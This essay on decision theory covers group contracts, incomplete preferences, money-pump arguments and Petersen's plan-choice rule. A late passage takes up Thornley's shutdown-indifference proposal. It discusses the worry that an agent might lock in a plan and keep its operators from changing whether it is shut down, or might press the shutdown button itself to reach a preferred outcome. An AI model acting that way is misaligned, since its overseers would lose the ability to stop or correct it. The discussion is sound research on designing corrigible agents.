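If the burden of negotiating outweighs the 0.25 that either man expects to gain, they will keep their vetoes. The men also want different contracts. If John always yields, David would like to yield just over one time in six, while John would like David to yield just under two times in three. Each may hold out for better terms or exaggerate how much he minds giving way. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that a breakdown in bargaining could leave the gaps in the group's ranking. Members may also dislike haggling or leaving decisions to chance, which affects whether they gain by agreeing.

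Wentworth and Lorell use the point to challenge economists who deny that most markets have a representative agent, asking why those economists are not rich yet. If the members of a market could all gain from a contract, a third party could arrange it and take a share of the gains.

The challenge has some force for financial markets, where many firms already make money by designing contracts. But unclaimed gains do not imply easy profits, because the third party would have to find out what people want, persuade them to sign and enforce the deal. Evidence from households is mixed. Browning and Chiappori did not reject efficiency for Canadian couples, but Udry found families in Burkina Faso that seemed to leave gains unclaimed. Those family members knew one another well and dealt with one another every season, so they were better placed to make a deal than most members of a market.

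### Members who look ahead

John and David judge each offer as if it were the last, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia. They suggest it could make sense if someone else, such as a designer, had chosen the members' preferences in advance.

This is not a serious problem in the example with one offer, because the men have nothing later to anticipate. Each man's veto is the right choice for him at that stage, and the contract still helps both of them beforehand.

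With two offers, the men still need the contract to get pepperoni, even if they foresee both offers. Suppose they hold mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. John would accept the anchovy if he could be sure of moving on to pepperoni. But he can predict that David will veto the pepperoni once they have the anchovy, so John vetoes the anchovy. They keep mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David would be better off if he could bind himself not to use his veto.

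Foresight changes what the members should rank. If many people are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David may both want to trade pepperoni for mushroom so that they can then trade mushroom for sausage. Wentworth and Lorell propose replacing each man's utility for a topping with the value of holding it, given the trades that may follow. The value of holding mushroom can fall as time runs out, or when the men learn that fewer people want it than they thought. The members would therefore have to agree on a policy for responding to new information, not just a fixed ranking of toppings.

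### When members disagree about the probabilities

A contract that seems fair to one member may seem unfair to another who expects different offers. Suppose David still thinks they will hold mushroom with probability 1/4, but John thinks the probability is 3/4. Each man expects to be the one who usually gives way. If John always yields, David will accept a contract only if he himself yields less than two-thirds of the time, but John would refuse even if David always yielded. Having John yield less often does not help, because David can then offer less in return, so no contract of this kind appeals to both.

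If we reverse their beliefs, so that David expects mushroom and John expects anchovy, the disagreement makes a deal easier because each expects the other to yield more often. They can both agree to yield every time, without a random draw, and each expects to gain 1.25.

Wentworth and Lorell note that disagreement also makes new kinds of contract possible, such as bets and insurance. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell analyse an example in which Alice and Bob must tell an agent, such as a robot or a company, how to divide a cake before they see its colour. Each person gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

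If they split the cake, each gets 20. If they agree to give it all to Alice when it is red and all to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can carry out this agreement. Such an agent would give Alice everything if her weight were above 2/3, give Bob everything if it were below 1/3, and split the cake if it were in between. The colour could affect its choice only by breaking ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and Critch and Russell show that even then either Alice or Bob would do worse than under the agreement.

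They prove that an efficient agent must use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. Critch (2017) derived this rule earlier, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) return to it in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. If the members share their beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same number, so their relative weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do.

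The group's plan is still optimal for an imaginary single agent. This agent is unsure whether it has Alice's utility function and lives in a world that fits her beliefs, or has Bob's utility function and lives in a world that fits his. Seeing a red cake makes it more confident that it lives in Alice's world. So the members can agree on a complete ranking of plans even though they disagree about the facts. But this does not give them the fixed ranking of outcomes we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem, because the ranking of ways to divide the cake changes with the cake's colour.

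The agreement also gives the loser a strong reason to back out. Once Bob sees a red cake, he gets nothing if he keeps the agreement but would get 20 if he could insist on a split. Critch and Russell warn that such contracts help only if people are still willing to honour them after their bets are settled.

### Whether agreement based on opposite beliefs should count

Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the colour. Their expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet, whatever probability we assign to red, and to 40 if they split the cake. An outsider responsible for both of them might therefore refuse to arrange the bet, even though they both want it.

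Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, discusses a similar case in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, and each gets a utility of 1 from winning and 0 if there is no duel. Losing gives the first man −5 and the second 0. The first man's expected utility from the duel is therefore 0.1 and the second's is 0.85, so both want to fight. A group that averaged their utilities and beliefs would give each man an even chance of winning. It would value a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2, for an expected utility of −0.75, and would forbid the duel.

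The conflict is general. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) proves that when members' beliefs or utilities differ enough, a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must have some form of dictator. Under a stronger unanimity condition, such a group may be impossible. Many of the best-known alternatives to expected utility have the same problem. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) shows that, for a wide class of preferences under uncertainty, consistent aggregation is impossible unless everyone maximizes expected utility and has the same beliefs.

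In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by weakening the unanimity condition. They argue that a society need not endorse a choice that its members all favor because of contradictory beliefs. If it has to respect unanimity only for choices on which the members' beliefs are identical, its utilities and its probabilities can both be weighted sums of the members'.

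Dietrich objects that such a group will not learn rationally from evidence. Suppose there are three possibilities: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or they are equally strong but the second has a better weapon. The averaging group assigns these probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Everyone then learns that the second man does not have a better weapon. The group should now give the first man a 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, chance of being stronger, based on its earlier probabilities, which makes the duel slightly worthwhile. But if it averages the members' updated beliefs instead, it gives him a 72% chance and still forbids the duel. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group avoids this problem only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

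These rules may suit a planner who wants to make reasonable decisions for a group, but they do not predict which contract the members would sign. Alice and Bob each judge a contract by their own beliefs, so they prefer the bet. When members disagree about the facts, then, the argument that they would bargain to an efficient outcome does not show that they would form the kind of rational group that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler or Dietrich describe.

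### Coalitions that do not maximize expected utility

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agency, thinks a sensible coalition may violate expected utility theory even when its members agree about the probabilities. He imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must choose where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California, and they will move there if he gets it.

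Garrabrant proposes that such a couple should maximize a geometric average of the members' expected utilities, which for two equal partners means maximizing their product. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If California is not an option, Boston wins with a product of 6 to Atlanta's 3. But suppose they are deciding in advance what to do if Bob does not get the job. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18. With Boston, they expect 2 and 8.6, a product of 17.2. They choose Atlanta because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

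This violates independence, since adding the same 80% chance of California to both sides reverses their preference. Even so, a trader can't exploit them by waiting until the job falls through and then offering to switch them to Boston for a small fee. They refuse to switch because they are following the plan they thought fair at the start.

Within each problem, the couple acts like an expected utility maximizer, as Harsanyi's group does. It departs from the theory because it chooses new weights for the members' utilities when its opportunities change. Any efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, as long as they can randomize between plans. With these numbers, the plan to fall back on Atlanta maximizes a sum in which Alice counts about 3.7 times as much as Bob. In the choice without California, the product rule gives the same result as maximizing a sum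 in which she counts 1.5 times as much.

Readers have raised two objections. The first is that a couple who could make side payments would do better to choose the city with the greatest total benefit and compensate whoever lost out. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they could not compensate each other efficiently, which is plausible for a decision as large as where to live. The second objection is that a rule like this is a procedure for making joint decisions and should not be called a preference. Bob would still be happier in Boston after the job falls through, and he goes to Atlanta only because he agreed to.

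Richard Ngo, who also studies the theory of agency, criticises weighted sums for being too rigid. Suppose that Alice and Bob each get the same utility from every slice of cake, however much they already have. A fixed weighted sum of their utilities is then highest when one of them gets all the cake, unless every division gives the same total. In that case, a slight increase in one person's weight or utility per slice would mean giving that person all the cake.

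The pizza contract has the same weakness. The only weighted sum it maximizes gives David a weight of 2/3, which makes anchovy and pepperoni equally good for the group. If pepperoni then came with a side dish worth 0.1 to each man, a group that kept this weight would always choose pepperoni over anchovy. David's expected utility would fall to about 2.3, below the 2.5 he had before he signed. To protect him, the men would need to adjust the weights or write the division of gains into the contract.

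A critic replied to Ngo that people who value every slice equally should be happy with an even chance of getting the whole cake, and could do better by giving it to whoever is easier to supply. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but answered that real ones would lie about how hard they were to satisfy, and that whoever found out they were getting no cake would try to leave the deal.

Ngo therefore suggests that members bargain over how to make decisions, and look for procedures in which each member does best by being honest. For example, two people can share a cake by letting one cut it and the other choose a piece. They could also each take charge of different kinds of decision, or vote. Such procedures still protect both people when they face unforeseen choices, whereas a weighted sum may then favour one of them completely.

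Ngo calls his proposal a rough sketch and acknowledges that honest procedures are hard to design and may not exist for every problem. He has not shown that members would choose them over a contract like Wentworth and Lorell's. A procedure can also fail to achieve possible gains. For example, if John decides about mushroom and David decides about anchovy, John will refuse to give up mushroom for anchovy and David will refuse to give up anchovy for pepperoni, just as they did when each had a veto.

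## Whether a single agent loses by leaving options unranked

John and David lose by keeping their vetoes because a contract would leave each of them better off. A person who cannot rank law and music has no one to make such a contract with. The usual objection to leaving them unranked is that she could make a series of choices, each acceptable to her at the time, and end up with something she likes less than what she started with. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

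### The pump, swap by swap

Suppose a woman has an offer from a law firm that comes with a $200 signing bonus. Let A be the legal job without the bonus, A+ the same job with it, and B a job in an orchestra. She prefers A+ to A, and she has a preferential gap between B and either version of the legal job. A recruiter tells her in advance that she can make two swaps:

1. She may exchange A+ for B. She prefers neither, so her preferences allow the swap.
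2. If she now has B, she may exchange it for A. She prefers neither of these, so her preferences allow this swap too.

If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A, although she could have kept A+ by doing nothing.

If she had been indifferent between B and either version of the legal job, she would have avoided the loss, because the $200 difference would have made her refuse one of the swaps. The money pump works only if she leaves B unranked against both versions despite that difference.

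But her preferences don't require either swap. She may keep A+, or take B and stop there. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing, because rationality always permits her to go along but doesn't always require it. Gustafsson concedes that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money. If she stops at B, the recruiter has only exchanged a job in an orchestra for a job in a law firm, and he may not have wanted that exchange.

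### Where the mistake is supposed to lie

Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. A woman who makes both swaps does exactly that. To find out which of her choices was the mistake, Gustafsson adds three principles:

- Rational decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
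- Decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what is still available at that point.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

Suppose she makes both swaps and her beliefs and preferences are rational. Decomposition implies that one of the swaps was irrational. Separability rules out the second, because A+ was no longer available and she had no preference between B and A, so the first was irrational. Future-choice independence implies that the first swap was irrational even if she would have stopped at B.

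This gives a cautious rule for an agent who can either take an option now or go on to choose between a worse version of it and some other option. She should take the first option now unless she prefers the other option to the worse version. If she follows this rule, she keeps A+ and avoids the pump.

### A pump that forces her to pay

The same caution causes her problems in another case. Suppose bonuses of up to $200 never settle her choice between law and music, though she always prefers a larger bonus in the same job. She has the legal job with a $200 bonus, and the recruiter describes four offers, each available only if she refuses the ones before it.

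| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law with $100 | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | law with no bonus | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | orchestra with $100 | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | orchestra with no bonus | she keeps law with $200 |

She can work out what to do by starting from the last offer.

- At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might do either.
- Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her in the orchestra with no bonus, which is worse than the orchestra with $100. It could not lead to anything she prefers to the orchestra with $100. Caution tells her to accept.
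- Offer 2 is now in effect a choice between law with no bonus and the orchestra with $100. She might do either.
- Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her in law with no bonus, which is worse than law with $100, and could not lead to anything she prefers to law with $100. Caution tells her to accept.

So she takes the legal job with $100, although she could have kept it with $200 by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing. Gustafsson adds that if small sums of money never close the gaps in her preferences, a longer version could make her pay a large sum to get rid of the recruiter.

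The pump works only if adding a small bonus to either job leaves the two unranked, which Gustafsson assumes. He reasons that if the agent finds the jobs hard to compare, a small change to either one shouldn't settle which she prefers. He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. Otherwise, whether she was rational would depend on which offers recruiters happened to make her. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely these offers are.

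### Objections to the premises

The agent's caution in the four-offer pump can seem misplaced. She could refuse all four offers, or refuse the first two and accept the orchestra with $100, and no available outcome is better than either of these. She does neither because she thinks she might choose badly later, although that choice is entirely hers. If she is sure that she would keep the legal job at offer 4, it is hard to see why she should pay $100 to avoid reaching that offer.

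Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on her beliefs, so it holds even if she is certain what she will do. He recognises that a related objection would work, namely that if she has a rule for settling such choices, it would be irrational for her to break it when the time comes. But this contradicts separability, since at offer 4 she prefers neither of the two remaining jobs to the other.

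Much therefore depends on separability, which Gustafsson defends by comparing options that are no longer available to sunk costs. Gustafsson argues that once the woman in the first pump has B, she can no longer get A+, so that option should not affect whether she now prefers B or A. The comparison is not quite fair. Someone who sits through a dull play because she paid for the ticket does something she would rather not do. The woman who stays with B because she gave up A+ does not prefer A, so she uses the past only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

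Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to decomposition. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A+ and A+ above A, and the other with A+ above A and A above B. Swapping A+ for B is right on the first ranking, and then swapping B for A is right on the second, but making both swaps is wrong on each. The series could then be irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the series would be useless if it never ruled out any particular swap, since she can only make one choice at a time. He accepts that one might want to say that the ban rules out the final swap, in which case decomposition survives but separability must be rejected.

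In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that the money-pump argument for completeness is not a theorem. A theorem can be proved without substantive assumptions, but a money-pump argument needs several, and he thinks one of the assumptions in this argument is probably false. He also asks a slightly different question from Gustafsson, who wants to know what rationality requires. Thornley wants to know whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences. Showing that separability is a norm doesn't answer his question if capable agents can do well without it.

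*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes how an agent might look at the whole tree of possible choices, pick a final outcome that does not involve having paid for nothing, and stick to the plan. Its example is someone with cyclic preferences about pizza toppings, who admits that the plan may require choosing a topping she likes less than another on offer. This is a real drawback of planning with cyclic preferences. The woman with the job offers can avoid it, because she can keep A+ or stop at B without ever choosing something she likes less than another available option.

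Some people object to completeness because nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson has a good answer, which is to treat a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. But this answer does not cover someone who has compared law and music at length and still has no ranking.

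### Rules for choosing with gaps

If separability is optional, whether gaps in an agent's preferences harm her depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. To compare some rules for such choices, we need a second case besides the pump. Suppose she starts with A, the legal job without a bonus. She may swap A for B, and may then swap B for A+. Making both swaps would give her a sure gain of $200. The table shows where she can end up in each case if she knows all the offers in advance.

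| Rule | Pump: starts with A+, offered B, then A | Gain: starts with A, offered B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Take any maximal option, one step at a time | A+, B or A | A, B or A+ |
| Veto rule | A+ | A |
| Take nothing worse than an option already given up | A+ or B | A, B or A+ |
| Pick any maximal plan and follow it | A+ or B | B or A+ |

If a woman chooses any maximal option at each step, meaning any option to which she prefers no other available option, she can lose $200 in the money pump and miss out on $200 in the other case.

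The veto rule protects her from the pump because she gives up what she has only for something she prefers. The same restriction makes her miss the gain, because she will not trade A for B and so is never offered A+. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, uses this to answer Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences follow dominated plans. On his reading, they assume that the agent looks only one step ahead and leaves its present position only for something it prefers. He attributes the missed gains to those two habits rather than to the gaps in the agent's preferences.

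The veto rule can also make harmless behaviour look incoherent. She keeps A when offered B, and she keeps B when offered A+. An observer who assumes she likes the job she keeps at least as much as the one she turns down would conclude that she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A+. By transitivity, she would like A at least as much as A+, yet she always trades A for A+ when she can. Michael Mandler has shown that such attachment to the status quo can look intransitive without harming the agent. Here, she never trades down under the veto rule, though she can still miss a gain, as the table shows.

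A rule against taking anything worse than an option already given up is less restrictive than the veto rule. It lets her exchange A+ for B and then forbids her to exchange B for A. But it applies only to options she has already given up, so it doesn't require her to pursue a later gain. If she keeps A at the first step of the second case, she doesn't break the rule, because nobody has offered her A+ yet. She has to compare whole plans to avoid both mistakes.

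### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls Strong Maximality. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option it ranks below another available option. It then eliminates any option it regards as equally good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more.

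The extra elimination matters only if preferences are intransitive, and Bradley thinks they reasonably can be. He imagines a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only as ranges.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as no difference. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked, although transitivity would require ranking Ann above Carol. If the teacher chose one of the three for a prize, the ordinary Maximization Rule would allow Ann or Carol. Strong Maximality would allow only Ann, because Carol ranks equally with Bob, and Ann ranks above him.

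Bradley replaces transitivity with the requirement that no chain of weak preferences leads back to its start through a strict one. This condition is called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. For finitely many options, Strong Maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition. Transitive preferences always meet it, and for them Strong Maximality permits the same choices as the ordinary rule.

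Petersen applies this to plans. At any point, a plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- no other plan that meets the first condition now was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier point.

In the pump, the woman starts with three plans, which end in A+, B and A. She prefers A+ to A, so the plan of making both swaps is ruled out, and she may keep A+ or swap to B. If she swaps to B and the recruiter then offers A, both remaining plans meet the first condition, since she has no preference between B and A. But staying with B was acceptable at the start and ending with A was not, so under the second condition she must stay with B. Under the rule in the four-offer pump, she can end up with the legal job and $200 or the orchestra and $100, but never with the legal job and only $100.

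The second condition is a partial tie-breaker, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less than another available option. But it violates separability, because her choice at the second swap depends on A+, which is no longer available. Petersen's rule therefore shows that an agent can avoid Gustafsson's conclusion by choosing only slightly differently, but not that his premises are consistent with rational gaps.

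### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent exploitable if its preferences can force it into a sure loss. An agent fails to be opportunistic if its preferences allow it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even if they do not force it to. Opportunism is a stronger requirement than not being exploitable, since an agent that never accepts a sure loss cannot be forced into one.

If an agent knows the outcome of every choice, Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality are enough to make it unexploitable, even if it looks only at the step in front of it. They don't make it opportunistic, as the original pump shows. For opportunism Petersen relies on his full rule, and he considers three ways of planning:

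- A naive agent makes a fresh plan at every step. Under his rule, whatever plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it goes along, and whatever it accepts later was already acceptable at the start. It can reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. Strong Maximality alone can fail here, because working backwards compares only a few options at a time. With the second condition added, the agent always reaches a strongly maximal outcome.
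- A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. It is opportunistic by construction.

When chance is involved, the result for naive agents requires the assumption that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails if, for example, an orchestra offers the woman a job only when it predicts that she would stay for five years. Agents with complete preferences face the same difficulty. The result for sophisticated agents who follow Petersen's rule does not require the assumption.

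These results for chance assume that the agent has precise probabilities and ranks plans by expected multi-utility. That commits the agent to one side of a question philosophers still dispute. Francis and Gustafsson contrast Stochastic Dominance, which requires a preference for a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, with Statewise Maximality, under which an agent need not prefer a gamble to an alternative that is certain not to give a worse outcome. An agent who follows Statewise Maximality may have no preference between the two career gambles that differ by a dollar. Petersen's proofs do not cover her, because his agent must prefer the gamble with the extra dollar.

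### Options she did not see coming

Real agents often do not know what they will be offered. If the woman takes the legal job without a bonus, unaware that the orchestra would have led to the legal job with $200, she has missed a gain. Petersen points out that her preference gaps did not cause this, because a woman who was indifferent between the legal job and the orchestra could have made the same choice and had the same regret.

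A harder case arises when new options appear after she has chosen. Suppose she joins the orchestra and turns down the legal job with a $200 bonus. The next day, the law firm unexpectedly offers her the same job with a $100 bonus. She has no preference between this offer and the orchestra, but if she accepts, she will have $100 less than if she had taken the job the day before. Petersen extends his rule to forbid accepting, on the principle that an agent should never choose an option when it knows it could have had a better one earlier. Under the extended rule, she must stay in the orchestra, although her preferences alone would let her leave.

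This is a small instance of trammelling. The worry is that enough such episodes will narrow what she may choose until she behaves as though she had ranked everything. Petersen proves some limits on trammelling for cases without chance events.

Trammelling does not occur if discovering further choices brings no new options. If the firm had repeated its original offer of $200, she could have taken it or stayed. Even when new options appear, the agent can still choose freely among available options it cannot rank against each other, as long as it prefers nothing else to any of them. This result requires transitive preferences.

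Suppose the options can be sorted into comparability classes, so that the agent ranks every pair within a class and no pair drawn from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The best option in each class is never worse than anything the agent gave up, because the agent can compare it only with members of its own class. If the woman considers law, music and teaching at ten salaries each, and doesn't rank jobs in different careers whatever they pay, repeated choice could close off 27 of the 30 options, but the best-paid job in each career would remain open.

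The count assumes that comparability is transitive, so that an agent who can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Most of the gaps described so far violate this assumption. Nora ranks both mushroom and anchovy below sausage but does not rank mushroom against anchovy, so her toppings do not divide into comparability classes. Careers do not either, if a large enough salary would settle the matter. The woman can then compare a modest legal job with a very lucrative one, and the lucrative one with the orchestra, but not the modest one with the orchestra. For gaps of this kind, the guarantee covers only unranked options that no other option beats, and there may be only one unbeaten option.

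Petersen himself notes two other limits. He does not cover agents who are unaware of later options and also face chance events. When the agent knows the whole decision tree, he relies on a conceptual argument he wrote with Eric Chen rather than a proof.

### Whether choosing a plan already completes the ranking

The conceptual argument is that a plan covers every situation the agent might meet, so if several plans are permissible at the start, the agent may follow any of them to the end. Petersen and Chen imagine a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But it was free to go either way, so its walk does not show that it preferred the hay.

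Wentworth replied that this moves the problem without solving it. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The trammelling then happens all at once, before the first step. Someone who wanted the agent not to adopt a completion would still object, even though we could not have known which one it would adopt.

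An example with the same structure as one of Petersen's shows how far this is right. Nora cannot rank coffee against tea, whether or not either comes with a biscuit, but she prefers each drink with a biscuit to the same drink without. On Monday a café will offer her a choice between plain coffee and tea with a biscuit. On Tuesday it will offer her coffee with a biscuit or plain tea. She knows this in advance, and she cares what she gets over the two days but not in what order.

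| Monday | Tuesday | Permissible? | A completion that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee with biscuit | yes | all coffee above all tea |
| tea with biscuit | tea | yes | all tea above all coffee |
| tea with biscuit | coffee with biscuit | yes | drinks with biscuits above drinks without |
| coffee | tea | no | none |

The last plan is impermissible because tea with a biscuit on Monday and coffee with a biscuit on Tuesday would give her the same two drinks plus two biscuits. So if Nora has plain coffee on Monday, Petersen's rule requires her to have coffee again on Tuesday, although she does not prefer it to tea. From Monday onwards, she therefore behaves like someone who ranks coffee first.

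The example generalises. If an agent with transitive preferences picks a maximal plan, it prefers no other plan to that one, so we can complete its ranking of plans in a way that puts the chosen plan at the top. Wentworth is therefore right that the behaviour of an agent that follows one plan from start to finish will always fit some complete ranking.

Petersen replies that an agent's choices can fit a complete preference ranking without the agent having one. Following Bradley, he distinguishes between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choices the agent actually makes. An agent offered A, A+ and B will choose A+ or B. If it chooses B, we can't infer that it prefers B to A+, because it might choose A+ if we offered it the same options again.

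We also can't infer that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B. Suppose the menu were instead A+, B and B+, where B+ is an improved B. An indifferent agent would certainly choose B+, but an agent with a gap might choose A+. A single ranking with a gap predicts what the agent might choose from both menus, and no complete ranking does.

Petersen says that these menus need not follow one another in time. Suppose Nora knew that she would get both, one on each day, and cared about the total. Plain tea on Monday and coffee with a biscuit on Tuesday would then be impermissible, because she could have had the same drinks with an extra biscuit. So the plan she follows cannot include both of the choices that would expose the gap. We would see the gap only by asking what she might do on separate occasions, or by watching several people with her preferences.

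### Preferences and what choices reveal

Wentworth later suggested that he and Petersen were talking about different preferences. Petersen starts with a given set of preferences and asks whether his rule serves them well. Wentworth meant the preferences that the agent's choices reveal, which might have no gaps even if its starting preferences do. Petersen answered that choices reveal little by themselves. He thinks we should care about preferences because they help us predict what an agent will do next, and a complete set of preferences inferred from past choices can lead to wrong predictions.

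Another commenter objected that if a complete ranking can always account for what an agent did, a designer might as well build an agent with that ranking. This would be reasonable for a designer who wanted a particular course of behaviour, but it would not reproduce an agent that is equally willing to take several.

Which kind of preference matters depends on the purpose of the gaps. Thornley wants an AI system to have no preference between being shut down and carrying on, so that it will not spend resources on causing or preventing either. Wentworth feared that an agent following Petersen's rule would choose at the outset a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen agreed that having both plans permissible is not enough to prevent this. Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent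 treats gambles. Roughly, the agent must not mind moving probability between courses of events that differ in when it shuts down. Petersen argues that the gaps are necessary, even if they are not sufficient, because an agent with complete preferences would mind in at least some cases.

A third participant in the discussion raised a more specific difficulty about the case in which two swaps bring a sure gain. Let A and A+ be outcomes in which nobody has pressed the button, and B one in which somebody has. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that starts with A and can reach A+ only through B will not stay at A, because A is worse than A+. It will go to B, and may then go on to A+. Petersen replied that the agent has no reason to favour ending with B or ending with A+, since both are permissible. That is correct, but the agent still has a reason to leave A, which requires pressing the button. An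 agent that followed the veto rule would leave the button alone and give up the improvement.

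## When results about groups hold for single agents, and the reverse

Wentworth and Lorell state the conclusion of their pizza argument in two ways. The first is that subagents that each maximize utility have an incentive to sign contracts that turn them into a single utility maximizer. The second is that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit in advance or modify itself so that its preferences become complete. The second version doesn't mention parties who could make a deal, so it would also apply to Nora, who eats alone and ranks the toppings as John and David rank them together.

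In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth explained how he gets from the group version to the single-agent version. He suggested that if the subagents representing an agent's preferences would trade with each other, an agent that simply has those preferences would commit to acting the same way. He added that he had never worked through the mathematics.

Petersen was not convinced. He said that a group of subagents might be one way to create an agent with incomplete preferences, but that it differs from a single agent with one incomplete ranking. According to his theorems, an agent that follows his rule for choosing plans cannot predictably do better by its own preferences. He therefore asked for an example in which the agent itself, not the negotiating subagents, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done.

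A third participant thought that the parts were unnecessary. An agent could notice that its ranking factorizes, or splits into several complete rankings. It could then make trades between these rankings to gain resources without doing worse on any of them. On this view, nobody can improve on Petersen's agent because it has in effect already made these trades. Petersen answered that when his rule leaves two options open, the agent might always take one, always take the other, or switch back and forth. He did not think this looked like the result of two subagents negotiating how often each gets its preferred option.

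### One agent in place of John and David

The pizza problem with a single trade is small enough to test the conjecture on. Suppose Nora will hold mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. She will then get the same offer as David and John, which is to trade mushroom for anchovy if she holds mushroom, or anchovy for pepperoni if she holds anchovy. She ranks lotteries by expected multi-utility, and her set contains two utility functions, one with David's numbers and one with John's, which she regards as two reasonable ways to value the toppings.

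The men's expected utilities also apply to her. Keeping whatever she holds has an expected utility of 2.5 on David's scale and 1.25 on John's, and she has no preference between that and giving up only mushroom, only anchovy, or both. But her expected utility rises to 2.75 on David's scale and 1.5 on John's if she always gives up mushroom and uses a random draw to give up anchovy one time in three.

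So Nora herself strictly prefers some commitment to keeping what she has, and she has no subagents to negotiate it. This supports Wentworth's conjecture without contradicting Petersen's theorems. Keeping whatever she holds amounts to following the veto rule, which she would never choose if she compared whole plans, including the random ones.

If she cannot randomize, the example fails, because keeping is then a maximal plan. Repeating the problem many times might substitute for randomizing. If she faces it every week and cares only about her totals, she could give up anchovy every third time she holds it.

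Whether Nora prefers the random plan also depends on her attitude to gambles. The plan never gives her a pizza that she prefers to the one she would have kept. If she starts with mushroom, she gets anchovy, which she cannot rank against it. If she starts with anchovy, she gets either anchovy or pepperoni, which she also cannot rank against each other. If she follows Statewise Maximality, she may therefore keep what she has, because that is certain not to turn out worse. She prefers the random plan only if she compares the overall chances of each topping and sees that a probability of one quarter has moved from mushroom to pepperoni. John and David cannot justify refusing the contract in this way, because each of them ranks every topping and expects more from the contract.

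Nora also has more choice than the men. The random plan shows that keeping is a mistake, but she does not have to adopt that plan. A plan is maximal for her if it always gives up mushroom or always gives up anchovy. If it did neither, she could make both trades slightly more often, by equal amounts, which would shift some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. She can therefore always give up mushroom and never give up anchovy, with expected utilities of 3 and 1. John would not sign a contract with those terms, because he expects 1.25 without one. The random draw in the men's contract ensures that neither of them loses by signing. Nora has nobody to compensate, so she can choose any of the three simple plans that make some trade.

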